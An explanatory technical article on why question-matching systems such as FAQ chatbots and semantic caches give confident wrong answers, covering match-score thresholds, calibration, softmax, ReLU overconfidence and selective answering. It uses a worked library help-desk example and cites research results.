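# Overconfidence of question-answering systems on unfamiliar questions, and how it is detected

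## How question-matching systems work and what overconfidence means

A question-matching system answers a new question by finding the most similar question in a store of earlier ones and returning the answer saved with it. Chatbots built on lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) work this way. So do the caches that companies place in front of a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to avoid paying twice for the same answer. Because the system can only return stored answers, someone whose question isn't covered should get no answer, or a referral to somebody who knows. In practice, the system may return the nearest answer with a high score. Such a system is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct.

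### From question to answer

Take an imaginary library help desk whose store holds four pairs, each made of one question and its answer:

1. When does the library close on weekdays? At 9 p.m.
2. How do I renew a loan? Open "My loans" in the catalogue and press "Renew".
3. How do I renew my library card? Bring photo identification to the front desk.
4. How do I book a study room? Use the booking page, up to a week ahead.

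A visitor types "How late are you open on Tuesday?" The system first converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces embeddings has learned to give texts of similar meaning similar lists, and the four stored questions already have theirs. Next the system measures how close the new embedding lies to each stored one, usually by cosine similarity:

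$$\text{sim}(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\|q\| \, \|e\|}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the new question and $e$ is the embedding of a stored one. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. The result is the match score, which is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and shrinks as they diverge.

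The system picks the stored question with the highest match score and compares that score with a threshold chosen by the operator, say 0.80. At or above the threshold, it returns the stored answer. Below it, the system abstains, which means that it gives no answer or hands the question to a person or another system. With invented scores, three visitors might fare as follows:

| New question | Weekday closing | Renew a loan | Renew a card | Study room | Result at a threshold of 0.80 |
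|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How late are you open on Tuesday? | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.36 | Returns "At 9 p.m." (right) |
| When does the library close on Saturdays? | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 | Returns "At 9 p.m." (wrong) |
| Can I bring my dog? | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.41 | Abstains |

The store covers the Tuesday question because one of its answers satisfies that question. The Saturday question is a near miss. It differs from a stored question by one word and scores higher than the Tuesday question, but this library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays, so the visitor gets a false match, a stored answer returned for a question it does not answer. No stored answer satisfies the dog question either, but its score is low enough that the system does not return one.

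The system never checks the stored answer against the new question. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on attacks against caches of this kind, distinguishes similarity, which is a relation between two questions, from validity, which is a relation between a stored answer and the incoming question. The answer can therefore be wrong even when the questions match perfectly. If the store wrongly lists the Matterhorn as the tallest mountain in the Alps, everyone who asks that question will get the wrong answer.

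### Where these systems run

FAQ chatbots are the most familiar case, and their stores can be small. *Triggered urn models for frequently asked questions (FAQ)* (2026) gives the example of a US government site on studying in America, with 37 question-answer pairs. Vishwanathan, Suresh and colleagues (2023) describe a commercial version in *Multi-Tenant Optimization For Few-Shot Task-Oriented FAQ Retrieval*, written at Verloop.io, a company that runs chatbots for other businesses. Experts in each business supply five to ten wordings of every stored question, and the software compares a customer's query with all of them by cosine similarity. If the best score is below the threshold, the software treats the query as out of scope. It can then show the closest few entries as suggestions or pass the customer to a human agent.

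Microsoft also sells an FAQ service, called custom question answering. Its help page, *Confidence score*, says the service scores answers from 0 to 100 and describes anything above 70 as high confidence, typically a good and complete answer. The minimum score for returning an answer is 0 unless the customer changes it, so the service returns every possible match by default. The page recommends a minimum of 50 for most projects. Microsoft will retire the service on March 31, 2029 and directs new projects to its Foundry models.

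Older tools left more of the matching to people. *How do I search for a book?* describes LibAnswers, a question-and-answer store at a university library. As a patron types, the software suggests stored questions, and the patron decides whether one fits. If none does, the software prompts the patron to e-mail a librarian. The chatbot instead uses the threshold to decide whether a stored question fits.

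Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, applied the same procedure to a far larger store of 65 million question-answer pairs, which they generated by machine from Wikipedia. Their retriever, RePAQ, returns the answer to the closest stored question.

A semantic cache stores a language model's past answers so that the operator can reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. In an example from *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025), someone has already asked which city is Canada's capital, so the cache can serve the same answer to "What is the capital of Canada?" without running the model again. The cache in *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) uses a similarity threshold of 0.90. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" typically score about 0.94, so the second query gets the answer to the first. Since weather changes,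 the cache discards each answer after five minutes.

Abstaining does less harm in a cache than in a chatbot. When the match score is too low, the language model simply answers the question afresh, and the user notices at most a delay. *MemBoost* (2026) describes two possible mistakes, a false hit, which delivers the answer to a different question, and a false miss, which only misses a chance to reuse a stored answer. Microsoft's semantic cache uses the opposite scale, where a lower score means a closer match, and the company's example sets the threshold at 0.15. Microsoft warns customers that, because the cache works by similarity, it can return responses that are "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe" for the current request.

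### Retrieving answers and retrieving documents

Many current chatbots also start by searching with embeddings, but they search for documents. The university assistant in *TAMUSA-Chat* (2026) embeds the question, finds the three closest passages in the university's documents, and combines them with the question and an instruction to be accurate. A language model then uses this combined text to write an answer.

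A question-matching system can answer a question correctly only if a person or program has already written down that question or one with the same answer, whereas a passage may contain the answer to a question nobody anticipated. Even taking into account millions of generated pairs, Lewis and colleagues describe the pairs available to earlier systems as covering substantially less knowledge than Wikipedia. However, a language model that reads passages can misread them or add something that is in none of them. A question-matching system returns its stored text word for word, so its mistakes come from choosing the wrong entry or from a fault in the entry. According to Vishwanathan and colleagues, many of their client businesses want word-for-word answers because company policy prescribes the wording. The operator can also show users which stored question the system matched, so a visitor who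 asks about Saturday and sees "weekdays" in the matched question can spot the error.

Some systems combine the two methods. *Marcel* (2025), another university assistant, uses the closest FAQ entry to guide its document search, and ordinary keyword search for questions outside the FAQ. A language model then writes the reply. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a system that keeps FAQ pairs and web-page text in separate indexes and gives the pairs priority when a query closely resembles a known question. In such hybrids, a bad match can still lead the language model to a wrong answer, though the model may detect the mismatch.

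### Unfamiliar, uncovered and wrong

A question is unfamiliar if it is unlike those in the store or in the system's training data, and uncovered if no stored answer satisfies it. A third condition is that the system returns a wrong answer. These conditions often occur together, but each can occur without the others, so a sign of one is not necessarily a sign of the rest.

A question can be worded unlike anything in the system's store and still get the right answer. Suppose someone asks a library's help desk, "Until what hour of a Wednesday may one linger among the stacks?" The stored weekday closing time answers this question, and if the match score is 0.81, it clears the threshold and the system returns the right answer. Microsoft's *Custom question answering best practices* gives a more ordinary example. The service can use a stored question about the price of Microsoft stock to answer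 "How much does a Microsoft share cost?", but the confidence score varies with the wording, even though the answer is just as correct.

The Saturday question, by contrast, is as familiar as a question can be without repeating a stored one, but the store does not cover it. If the librarians raise the threshold to 0.95, the system abstains instead of giving a wrong answer, but the question is still not covered.

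Suppose a visitor asks "How do I renew my borrower's card?" Entry 3 answers this ordinary question, but the word "borrower" might move the embedding towards loans, so that entry 2 scores 0.84 and entry 3 only 0.82. The visitor would then get instructions for renewing a loan. Real stores also contain questions that are easy to confuse. For example, Vishwanathan and colleagues list the business questions "Am I going to get a refund" and "When am I going to get the refund", which share most of their words but need different answers.

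Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, make similar distinctions for systems that pick an answer out of a passage. A question is unanswerable if no system or person could find the answer in the passage. But a particular system should abstain whenever it would get the answer wrong, which includes many questions that a better system could answer. Out-of-distribution (OOD) questions are those drawn from a different source or mix than the data used to build or tune the system. The paper argues that abstaining on all of them would be too cautious, because question-answering models get a fair share of them right. Detecting unfamiliar questions is therefore a different task from detecting wrong answers, and a good test result on one is weak evidence of performance on the other.

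### Coverage, risk, calibration and ranking

To judge when a system should abstain, its operator needs a set of test questions with known answers. Suppose the library tests its help desk on ten, including the five already described, and records for each the match score and whether the nearest stored answer is right:

| Match score | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
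|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers instead of abstaining. Risk is the error rate among the questions it answers. At a threshold of 0.80, the help desk answers seven of the ten questions and gets two of those wrong, so coverage is 70% and risk is 2/7, or about 29%. The Saturday question counts towards coverage because the system answers it, even though the store does not cover it. Researchers who study semantic caches call coverage the cache hit ratio, which *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of all queries for which the cache returns a stored response, correct or not.

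Each threshold gives one pair of values, and plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds produces the risk-coverage curve. If the library drops its threshold to zero, the help desk answers everything and risk rises to 40%. At 0.95 it answers only one question and gets it right, so coverage is 10% and risk is zero. Lower thresholds usually bring higher risk, as Kamath and colleagues note, but not always. At 0.90 the help desk answers three questions and gets one wrong. The risk of 33% is higher than at 0.80 because the Saturday error is near the top of the list. Above 0.96 the help desk answers nothing, so risk is undefined because there are no answers to divide by. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) cautions against reporting risk as zero in that case, since this would be misleading. To compare whole curves, *Knowing When Not to Answer*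 (2026) uses the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better, along with the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

Error rate and coverage can each make a system look better than it is when reported alone. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that may abstain, reports a comparison in which the error rate among attempted answers fell from 0.518 for the bare language model to 0.104 for the assistant, while coverage fell from 0.844 to 0.628. Whether the lower error rate justifies the lower coverage depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and on who handles the unanswered questions.

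Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated system, 90% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.90 are right, and confidence matches accuracy at every other level too. The seven answers that the library's help desk gives at a threshold of 0.80 have an average score of 0.88, but only 71% of them are right. The scores are therefore overconfident if read as probabilities, although seven answers are far too few to judge a real system. A cosine similarity is a geometric quantity, not a probability, but a user who sees 88 under the heading "confidence score" has little reason to read it any other way.

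AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a right answer) scores above a randomly chosen negative one (here, a wrong answer). A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Of the answers to the ten test questions, six are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 17 of these pairs, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

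A system can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a better embedding model gave the six right answers scores between 0.95 and 0.99 and the four wrong ones scores between 0.90 and 0.94, AUROC would be a perfect 1, and a threshold of 0.95 would remove every error. But the system would have at least 0.90 confidence in all ten answers when only six are right. Conversely, a system that gave all ten questions a score of 0.60 would be well calibrated, since six in ten answers are right, but its scores would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

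An operator can therefore repair calibration without improving ranking. Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities, which leaves their order almost unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested it on image classifiers and found that it reduced calibration error but brought the classifiers no closer to the best possible choice of which images to abstain on. Song, Li and Liu (2026) found a similar split in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, where they estimated whether a language model's final answer would be right partway through its mathematical reasoning. Working from a single score, their method improved the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, in all nine test settings. But it beat the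 best of the simpler methods on AUROC, a measure of ranking, in only one.

Kamath and colleagues point out that overconfidence can also harm the ranking of answers if it is greater on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. If a system overstates its confidence by the same amount everywhere, the ranking is unaffected and one correction fixes all the scores. But suppose that answers scored 0.90 are right nine times in ten on familiar questions and five times in ten on unfamiliar ones. Wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions then get the same score as right answers to the familiar ones, and no rescaling of the score can separate them.

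## Why an unfamiliar question gets a confident answer

A question-matching system always finds a nearest stored question, however poor the match. Its match score measures how similar the two questions are, but the person asking needs to know whether the stored answer fits the new question. All question-matching systems have both weaknesses. Some also use a formula that turns match scores into probabilities and discards how good the best match was, or a neural network whose confidence can grow as its input becomes less like its training data.

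### There is always a nearest entry

Without a threshold, the search returns the entry with the highest match score, however low that score is, as long as the store has at least one entry. The library's help desk would then answer "Can I bring my dog?" with the instructions for booking a study room, because that entry's score of 0.41 is the highest of four low scores.

A larger store covers more questions, but each new entry can also produce a false match. Adding entries can raise a question's highest match score but never lower it. If the library adds an entry about bringing food into the building, the dog question might score 0.75 instead of 0.41, even though the store still doesn't cover it.

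Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often a system that never abstains is right. They wanted to know how much of the success of question-answering models on three popular test sets came from memorised training data. For 1,000 questions from each test set, annotators looked for a training question that was a paraphrase and had the same answer. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries, 32.5% of the sampled questions had one. The researchers then built a simple nearest-neighbour model, a question-matching system with the training data as its store. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions answers that matched a reference answer exactly:

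| Model | Paraphrase in the training data | Only the answer in the training data | Neither | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, using embeddings | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| BART, a language model without a store | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 26.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 Wikipedia passages | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 51.4 |

The nearest-neighbour model can return only stored answers, so it was bound to score zero where none of them was right, but it still answered every question. When the right answer was stored with a different question, the model found it 7% of the time. Even when a paraphrase of the question was stored, it failed on about three questions in ten. BART had learned from the same kind of question-answer pairs and had to answer from memory. Its results were almost as lopsided, so a system can depend on having seen the question before even without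 an explicit store.

The study shows that the nearest-neighbour model answered uncovered questions wrongly. It measured accuracy but not confidence, so it does not show whether those answers had high match scores.

A similarity threshold can stop a poor match only if poor matches score clearly lower than good ones, which depends partly on the embedding model. Cosine similarities from one model in the widely used E5 family fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, according to *e5 large*, its developers' page on Hugging Face. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a post about a model trained with the same method, the user GiliGold reported scores for unrelated words: 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", 0.85 for "beautiful" and "wound", and 0.82 for "here" and a meaningless run of letters. These were single words rather than questions, but a threshold of 0.80 would do little to stop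 poor matches with such a model.

The developers replied that only the order of the scores matters, even if the differences are small. This is true when the task is to choose the best of several entries. A system that can abstain must also decide whether the best entry is good enough, which depends on how high its score is.

### Similarity is not validity

An embedding model with a wider range of scores would still leave a deeper problem. *Similarity Is Not Validity* states it with two sets of questions. Take a stored question $k$, its stored answer and a threshold $\tau$, and let $E$ be the embedding model. The valid set $V_k$ contains every question that the stored answer fully satisfies, including any conditions or instructions in the question. The accepted set $A_k$ contains every question similar enough to $k$ to pass the threshold:

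$$V_k = \{q : \text{the answer stored with } k \text{ satisfies } q\}$$

$$A_k = \{q : \cos(E(k), E(q)) \ge \tau\}$$

In an ideal system, $A_k$ and $V_k$ are identical. Otherwise, the system can produce a false match for a question in $A_k$ but outside $V_k$, and it misses a suitable answer for a question in $V_k$ but outside $A_k$.

Now suppose that an invalid question $q^-$ scores at least as high against $k$ as a valid question $q^+$. A threshold that accepts $q^+$ can be no higher than the score of $q^+$. It is then no higher than the score of $q^-$ either, so it accepts both. The library's weekday entry is a case of this, since the valid Tuesday question scored 0.88 and the invalid Saturday question scored 0.93:

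| Threshold | Tuesday question (valid) | Saturday question (invalid) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 or lower | accepts | accepts |
| above 0.88, up to 0.93 | rejects | accepts |
| above 0.93 | rejects | rejects |

No threshold gives the Tuesday visitor the answer while withholding it from the Saturday visitor. A single pair of visitors like this rules out a perfect threshold, but the harm depends on how common such pairs are.

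Similar questions with different answers are easy to produce in business data, where people ask the same question about different regions, periods and measures. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) reports that changing one of these details often leaves two questions with a cosine similarity above 0.95, even though each needs a different figure in reply. The developers tested their cache with 54 queries that should have reused a stored answer and 146 that should not have. All 146 passed the similarity threshold, while seven of the 54 rewordings fell below it. No single threshold could have accepted all the rewordings without also accepting all 146 of the other queries. The cache avoided false matches only because it ran further checks on each candidate after the similarity test. The developers assembled the test themselves, so it doesn't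 show how often customers ask such questions.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* reports results for larger and more ordinary collections. The researchers replayed three sets of prompts through a cache with an E5 embedding model and a similarity threshold of 0.90. They counted a reuse as valid if the collection's labels put both prompts in the same class. Only 15.8% of reuses were valid for 63,796 prompts from LMArena (a site where people compare chatbots), 14.2% for 60,000 search queries, and 53.3% for 45,000 classification prompts. E5's scores cluster near the top of the scale, which makes 0.90 a lenient threshold, so other models could do considerably better at the same setting. A stricter threshold would also help, but Schroeder and colleagues, who assembled these collections for vCache, found that the scores of correct and incorrect reuses overlap.

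Embeddings blur these distinctions because they compress a text of any length into a list of fixed size, and their training aims at general similarity of meaning. An added condition can change the required answer completely while moving the embedding very little. *Similarity Is Not Validity* expresses the loss in terms of information theory. Let $X$ be the full text of the stored question, the new question and the stored answer. Let $Z$ be the embeddings of the two questions, and $Y$ the fact of whether the stored answer is valid. The quantity $I(Y; X)$ measures how much the text reveals about validity, and

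$$I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) - I(Y; X \mid Z)$$

The last term is the information the text provides beyond what the embeddings provide. If it is greater than zero, every method that uses only the two embeddings has less information than a reader of the text. A better formula than cosine similarity can make fuller use of the information in the embeddings, but it cannot recover what was lost in producing them. $Z$ does not include the stored answer, which is why a perfect match with the Matterhorn entry does not trigger a warning.

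The equation does not show how large the loss is or whether better training could reduce it. Text can also score highly for reasons other than its meaning. In an extreme demonstration, *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) optimised meaningless character strings until their average score exceeded that of the best relevant passage in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and embedding model, though random strings almost never succeeded.

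### Similar tables without the answer

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, measured the loss in a related task. Their systems search for tables instead of stored questions, but compare embeddings in the same way. For each of 209 questions, the researchers prepared one table that contained the answer and several siblings, close variants that didn't contain it. The collection had 637 tables.

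In one of the paper's examples, the question is which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table for that quarter scores 0.88, but a sibling table for other periods scores 0.89 because it contains the value "14 days", which is close in meaning to "two weeks".

The best embedding model ranked a table from the right family first for 67.0% of the questions, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. So when it found the right family, it picked the right table about 27% of the time. Picking at random within the family would succeed 22% of the time, or 30% if tables missing a whole column are excluded. The embeddings were good at finding the subject, but they picked the right table on that subject only about as well as chance.

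The tables given to a language model affected its final answers, which the researchers scored by F1, a measure of agreement with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.755 with only the right table, 0.330 with the five tables that the best retriever ranked highest, and 0.014 with no table.

Tian and colleagues then altered the tables to test what affects the embeddings. When they cut each row down to the few values needed to identify it, one model found the right table among its top five 70% of the time, down from about 80%. When they instead shuffled the values within each column, so that the rows no longer contained the original facts, the same model still ranked the right table first 31% of the time, down from 37%. Both results suggest that the score depends more on the amount of related content than on how the facts fit together.

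The text contained enough information to rank the tables much better. A second model read the question together with each of the top ten candidate tables and re-sorted them, which raised the share of questions with the right table in first place from 18.2% to 57.4%. This model had the same size and starting weights as the embedding model, so scale doesn't explain the gain.

Training can also make embeddings more sensitive to these differences. A small embedding model that the researchers trained on sibling tables scored 49.3%, but it scored only 6.5% on a separate collection of real company tables. These results qualify the information argument, because embeddings trained on similar cases can keep the details that decide whether a source has the answer, though the ability may not carry over to different material.

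The researchers designed the siblings to be confusing, and a store of frequently asked questions may hold few entries that are so similar. The company tables provide a partial check because their similarities arose naturally. In a test with 77 questions and 217 of these tables, one embedding model found the right family for 94.8% of the questions but the right table for 14.3%. The collection is small and confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

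### Softmax compares entries only with each other

A system that reports the match score at least shows when the best match is poor. Some systems instead convert the scores of the closest entries into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the match score of entry $i$, and $p_i$ is its probability. $T$ is the temperature, a number the designer chooses. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores.

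Suppose the three closest entries to an uncovered question score 0.42, 0.20 and 0.15, and the temperature is 0.05. Dividing the scores by the temperature gives 8.4, 4 and 3. The exponentials of these are about 4,447, 55 and 20, so the top entry gets 4,447 out of 4,522, or 0.98. Suppose another question has an excellent match, with scores of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.65. Each score is 0.50 higher than before, which makes every exponential about 22,000 times larger. That factor cancels when each exponential is divided by the total, so the top entry again gets 0.98.

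The cancellation is easier to see if one divides the top and bottom by the exponential of the highest score, $s_1$:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} e^{(s_j - s_1)/T}}$$

At a given temperature, the result depends only on the gaps between the scores. These are 0.22 and 0.27 in both cases, so the results are the same. Changing the temperature changes both results equally. At 0.20, for instance, both fall to 0.63.

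The 0.98 is the probability that the top entry is right, assuming that one of the three is right. This assumption is false for an uncovered question, and softmax includes no test for it. Softmax can also give too little confidence to a covered question. If a store holds two wordings of the same question, they might score 0.95 and 0.94, with the next entry at 0.30. Softmax then gives the top entry only 0.55, because the two wordings split the probability. Unless the designer adds up the probabilities of entries that share an answer, the covered question gets much lower confidence than the uncovered one.

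Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, found the same problem in image classifiers. They had a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its softmax confidence was 1.0 for a photograph of the familiar kind and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which belonged to none of its categories. The raw scores behind those figures were quite different. To keep that difference, the researchers replaced softmax confidence with a quantity known as the negative energy:

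$$-E = T \log \sum_j e^{s_j/T}$$

This number rises and falls with the overall level of the scores. It was 11.19 for the familiar photograph and 7.11 for the house number.

The researchers tested the change on six collections of unfamiliar images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. The share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 51% to 33% on average. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six collections. In the help-desk example, the negative energies are about 0.42 and 0.92, nearly equal to the top match scores. For a question-matching system, the change therefore restores the information that softmax discarded, but near misses such as the Saturday question still score too high.

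Embedding models can acquire a similar blind spot during training. Developers often train them with a softmax-based loss, where the loss is the number that training minimizes. *RD-Suite* (2023), a benchmark for ranking systems, shows that this kind of loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The training rewards a model for scoring the right text above the wrong ones, however high or low the scores are. *Explain then Rank* (2024) notes that models trained in this way therefore have no calibrated scale.

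The training temperature helps to explain why even unrelated words get high scores. The E5 developers attribute the model's cosine similarity range of 0.7 to 1.0 to training at a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a lead of 0.10 in cosine similarity makes the right text about 22,000 times as probable as a wrong one. Small leads are enough to make the loss low, so training does little to push the scores of unrelated texts towards zero.

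### Networks that become more confident far from their data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of neural network classifiers becomes more confident, rather than less, when the input moves far enough from anything in the training data.

ReLU is a simple operation inside many networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A network built from ReLU and ordinary linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within region $l$, it computes its class scores by one linear formula, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, in which each row of the matrix $V^l$ belongs to one class. The theorem requires that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every positive $\varepsilon$, however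 small, there is a factor $\alpha$ and a class $k$ for which

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the confidence approaches 1.

The proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin through $x$. The regions are finite in number and convex, so the line eventually enters one and never leaves it. From there, every class score changes at a constant rate. Because the rows differ, one class almost always has a higher rate than all the others, and its lead keeps growing. Softmax converts this growing lead into growing confidence. For example, if two scores are $2\alpha$ and $1.5\alpha$, the confidence is 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$.

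Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing a lead by a fixed number only slows its growth. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs also fails, because the unfamiliar inputs it should catch get high confidence. The theorem does not hold for every kind of classifier. The researchers also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training points, spread their confidence almost evenly across the classes when the input is far from all of those points.

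A more restrictive condition of the theorem is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so the theorem does not directly apply to valid images. The researchers tested the idea by scaling up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The typical scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the enlarged noise back into the valid range of pixel values, and the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images.

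Real images from unfamiliar collections gave a milder result. The network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. The second figure is still far too high, because house numbers fit none of the network's classes.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) argues that a fall of this kind is common. It finds that as inputs diverge from the training data, a network's predictions often converge towards a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that guess would give every class the same low probability. The theorem remains true, but it describes what happens eventually along a straight line, and unfamiliar inputs in practice may never get that far.

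For question-matching systems, the theorem matters less than the other causes. Cosine similarity ignores length, so multiplying an embedding by ten leaves its match score unchanged. The theorem becomes relevant if a designer adds a ReLU classifier on top of the embeddings, for instance to choose among the stored answers. Even then, many systems first scale every embedding to length 1, which prevents the unlimited growth that the proof requires. Such a classifier can still be overconfident about an unfamiliar question, but the designer would have to test for that.

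## Relying on the match score and a threshold

Many operators rely on the match score alone to detect wrong answers, for practical reasons. The search already computes the score, so comparing it with a threshold takes almost no extra computation or time. When an answer is wrong, the operator can look up the matched question and often see why. A low score also often means that the store lacks the answer, as with the library visitor who asked about a dog. Despite near misses such as the Saturday question, a threshold is useful as long as right answers score higher than wrong ones often enough.

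RePAQ, the 2021 system that answers from 65 million machine-generated question-answer pairs, provides strong evidence that they can.

### RePAQ's retriever and reranker

RePAQ searches in two steps. Its retriever embeds the new question and finds the stored questions with the largest inner product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the vectors' lengths. Lewis and colleagues had no labelled paraphrases to train it on, so they trained it together with a second model that wrote answers. For each training question, the retriever fetched stored question-answer pairs, and the second model wrote an answer from each. The retriever learned to favour the pairs that helped produce the right answer. For instance, a stored question about the last year astronauts landed on the moon, with the answer "1972", helps with a question whose reference answer is "December 1972". After training,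 the researchers discarded the second model.

In the second step, a model called a reranker re-sorts the 50 closest pairs. It reads the new question, the stored question and the stored answer together and gives each pair a new score. The researchers trained it to score pairs with the right answer above pairs with a wrong one. On Natural Questions, the reranker raised the share of right answers from 41.2% to 47.7%. Adding a large reranker also cut the system's speed from 800 questions per second to six.

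A user who sees the matched question can often spot a wrong answer. For a question about the meaning of the name Didymus, the retriever's top match was a stored question about which language the name comes from, with the answer "Greek". The fifth match had the right answer, "twin".

### Abstaining and handing over

Lewis and colleagues compared RePAQ with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a slower model that reads 100 Wikipedia passages before writing an answer. Each system answered only the questions on which it was most confident. RePAQ used its match score as its confidence, and FiD used the probability it assigned to its own answer. When each system answered 75% of the questions, 59% of RePAQ's answers were right, compared with 55% of FiD's. When each answered 50%, RePAQ led by more than ten percentage points. FiD was more accurate only when the systems had to answer more than 85% of the questions.

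FiD was more accurate overall, at 51.4%, so RePAQ's lead came from better selection of which answers to withhold. The published figures suggest that at 75% coverage, only about 14% of the answers RePAQ withheld would have been right, compared with about 41% for FiD.

To improve FiD's confidence estimates, the researchers also trained a separate model to predict its errors from its answer probability and the scores of its 100 passages, but FiD still trailed RePAQ by seven points at 50% coverage. FiD did best when the researchers used RePAQ's match score to choose which questions it should answer. A close match in the store therefore indicated that the question itself was easier, perhaps because people often ask about facts that are easy to find.

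A system can also pass a question to another system when its own score is low. In the combined system, RePAQ tries each question first and passes it to FiD if the score is below a threshold chosen on validation data. RePAQ answered 57% of the Natural Questions test set itself. The combination was 2.1 times as fast as FiD alone and slightly more accurate, at 52.3%. With a lower threshold, RePAQ answered 80% of the questions, and the combination matched FiD's accuracy at 4.6 times its speed. The benefit was smaller on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions on which FiD was much stronger. There the combination scored 67.3% and FiD alone 67.6%.

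RePAQ abstains well partly because its stored question-answer pairs don't cover some questions. For 32% of the test questions, none of the 50 closest pairs had the right answer. In these cases, the stored questions RePAQ found were less similar to the test question than when it answered correctly, by 20 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 100. When RePAQ was right, the matched question was a paraphrase of the test question 89% of the time.

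When the system answered 75% of the questions, 41% of its answers still counted as wrong. The true share is probably lower, because answers had to match the reference exactly, so "1972" would count as wrong if the reference was "December 1972". But an operator who needs few errors would have to let the system answer far fewer questions.

### When the top score barely predicts success

Later results from document search are far less encouraging. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) tested 14 retrievers on BRIGHT, a benchmark of about 1,400 questions on subjects such as biology, programming and mathematics. The relevant documents are hard to find because recognising them takes reasoning, and they may share little wording with the question.

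The researchers used the score of the top document as the system's confidence. They counted a search as successful if the top ten documents included at least one labelled as relevant. The score predicted success little better than guessing, with AUROC ranging from 0.528 to 0.602. Checking the top 5, 25 or 50 documents instead made little difference.

BM25, a traditional keyword method, had the match scores that best separated successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.602. Diver, the retriever that ranked documents best, ranked them about twice as well as BM25 but had an AUROC of 0.584. A retriever can put the right document first for many questions and still give its successes and failures similar scores.

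The definition of success may explain some of the weakness. The score describes only the first document, but a search also counts as successful if the first document is useless and the fifth is relevant. A question-matching system returns only its first match, so this test does not directly measure how well that system's score would work.

### Choosing a threshold for a cache

Semantic caches are closer to the library's help desk, because they compare questions with questions. Tests of these caches show that a threshold is meaningful only for a particular embedding model, so an operator who changes the model has to choose a new threshold. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compares two embedding models. With MiniLM, random pairs of questions have a cosine similarity of about 0, and the median similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour is 0.55. With gte-base,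 random pairs average between 0.69 and 0.76. A threshold of 0.55 would accept about half of the nearest neighbours with MiniLM, but almost any pair of questions with gte-base.

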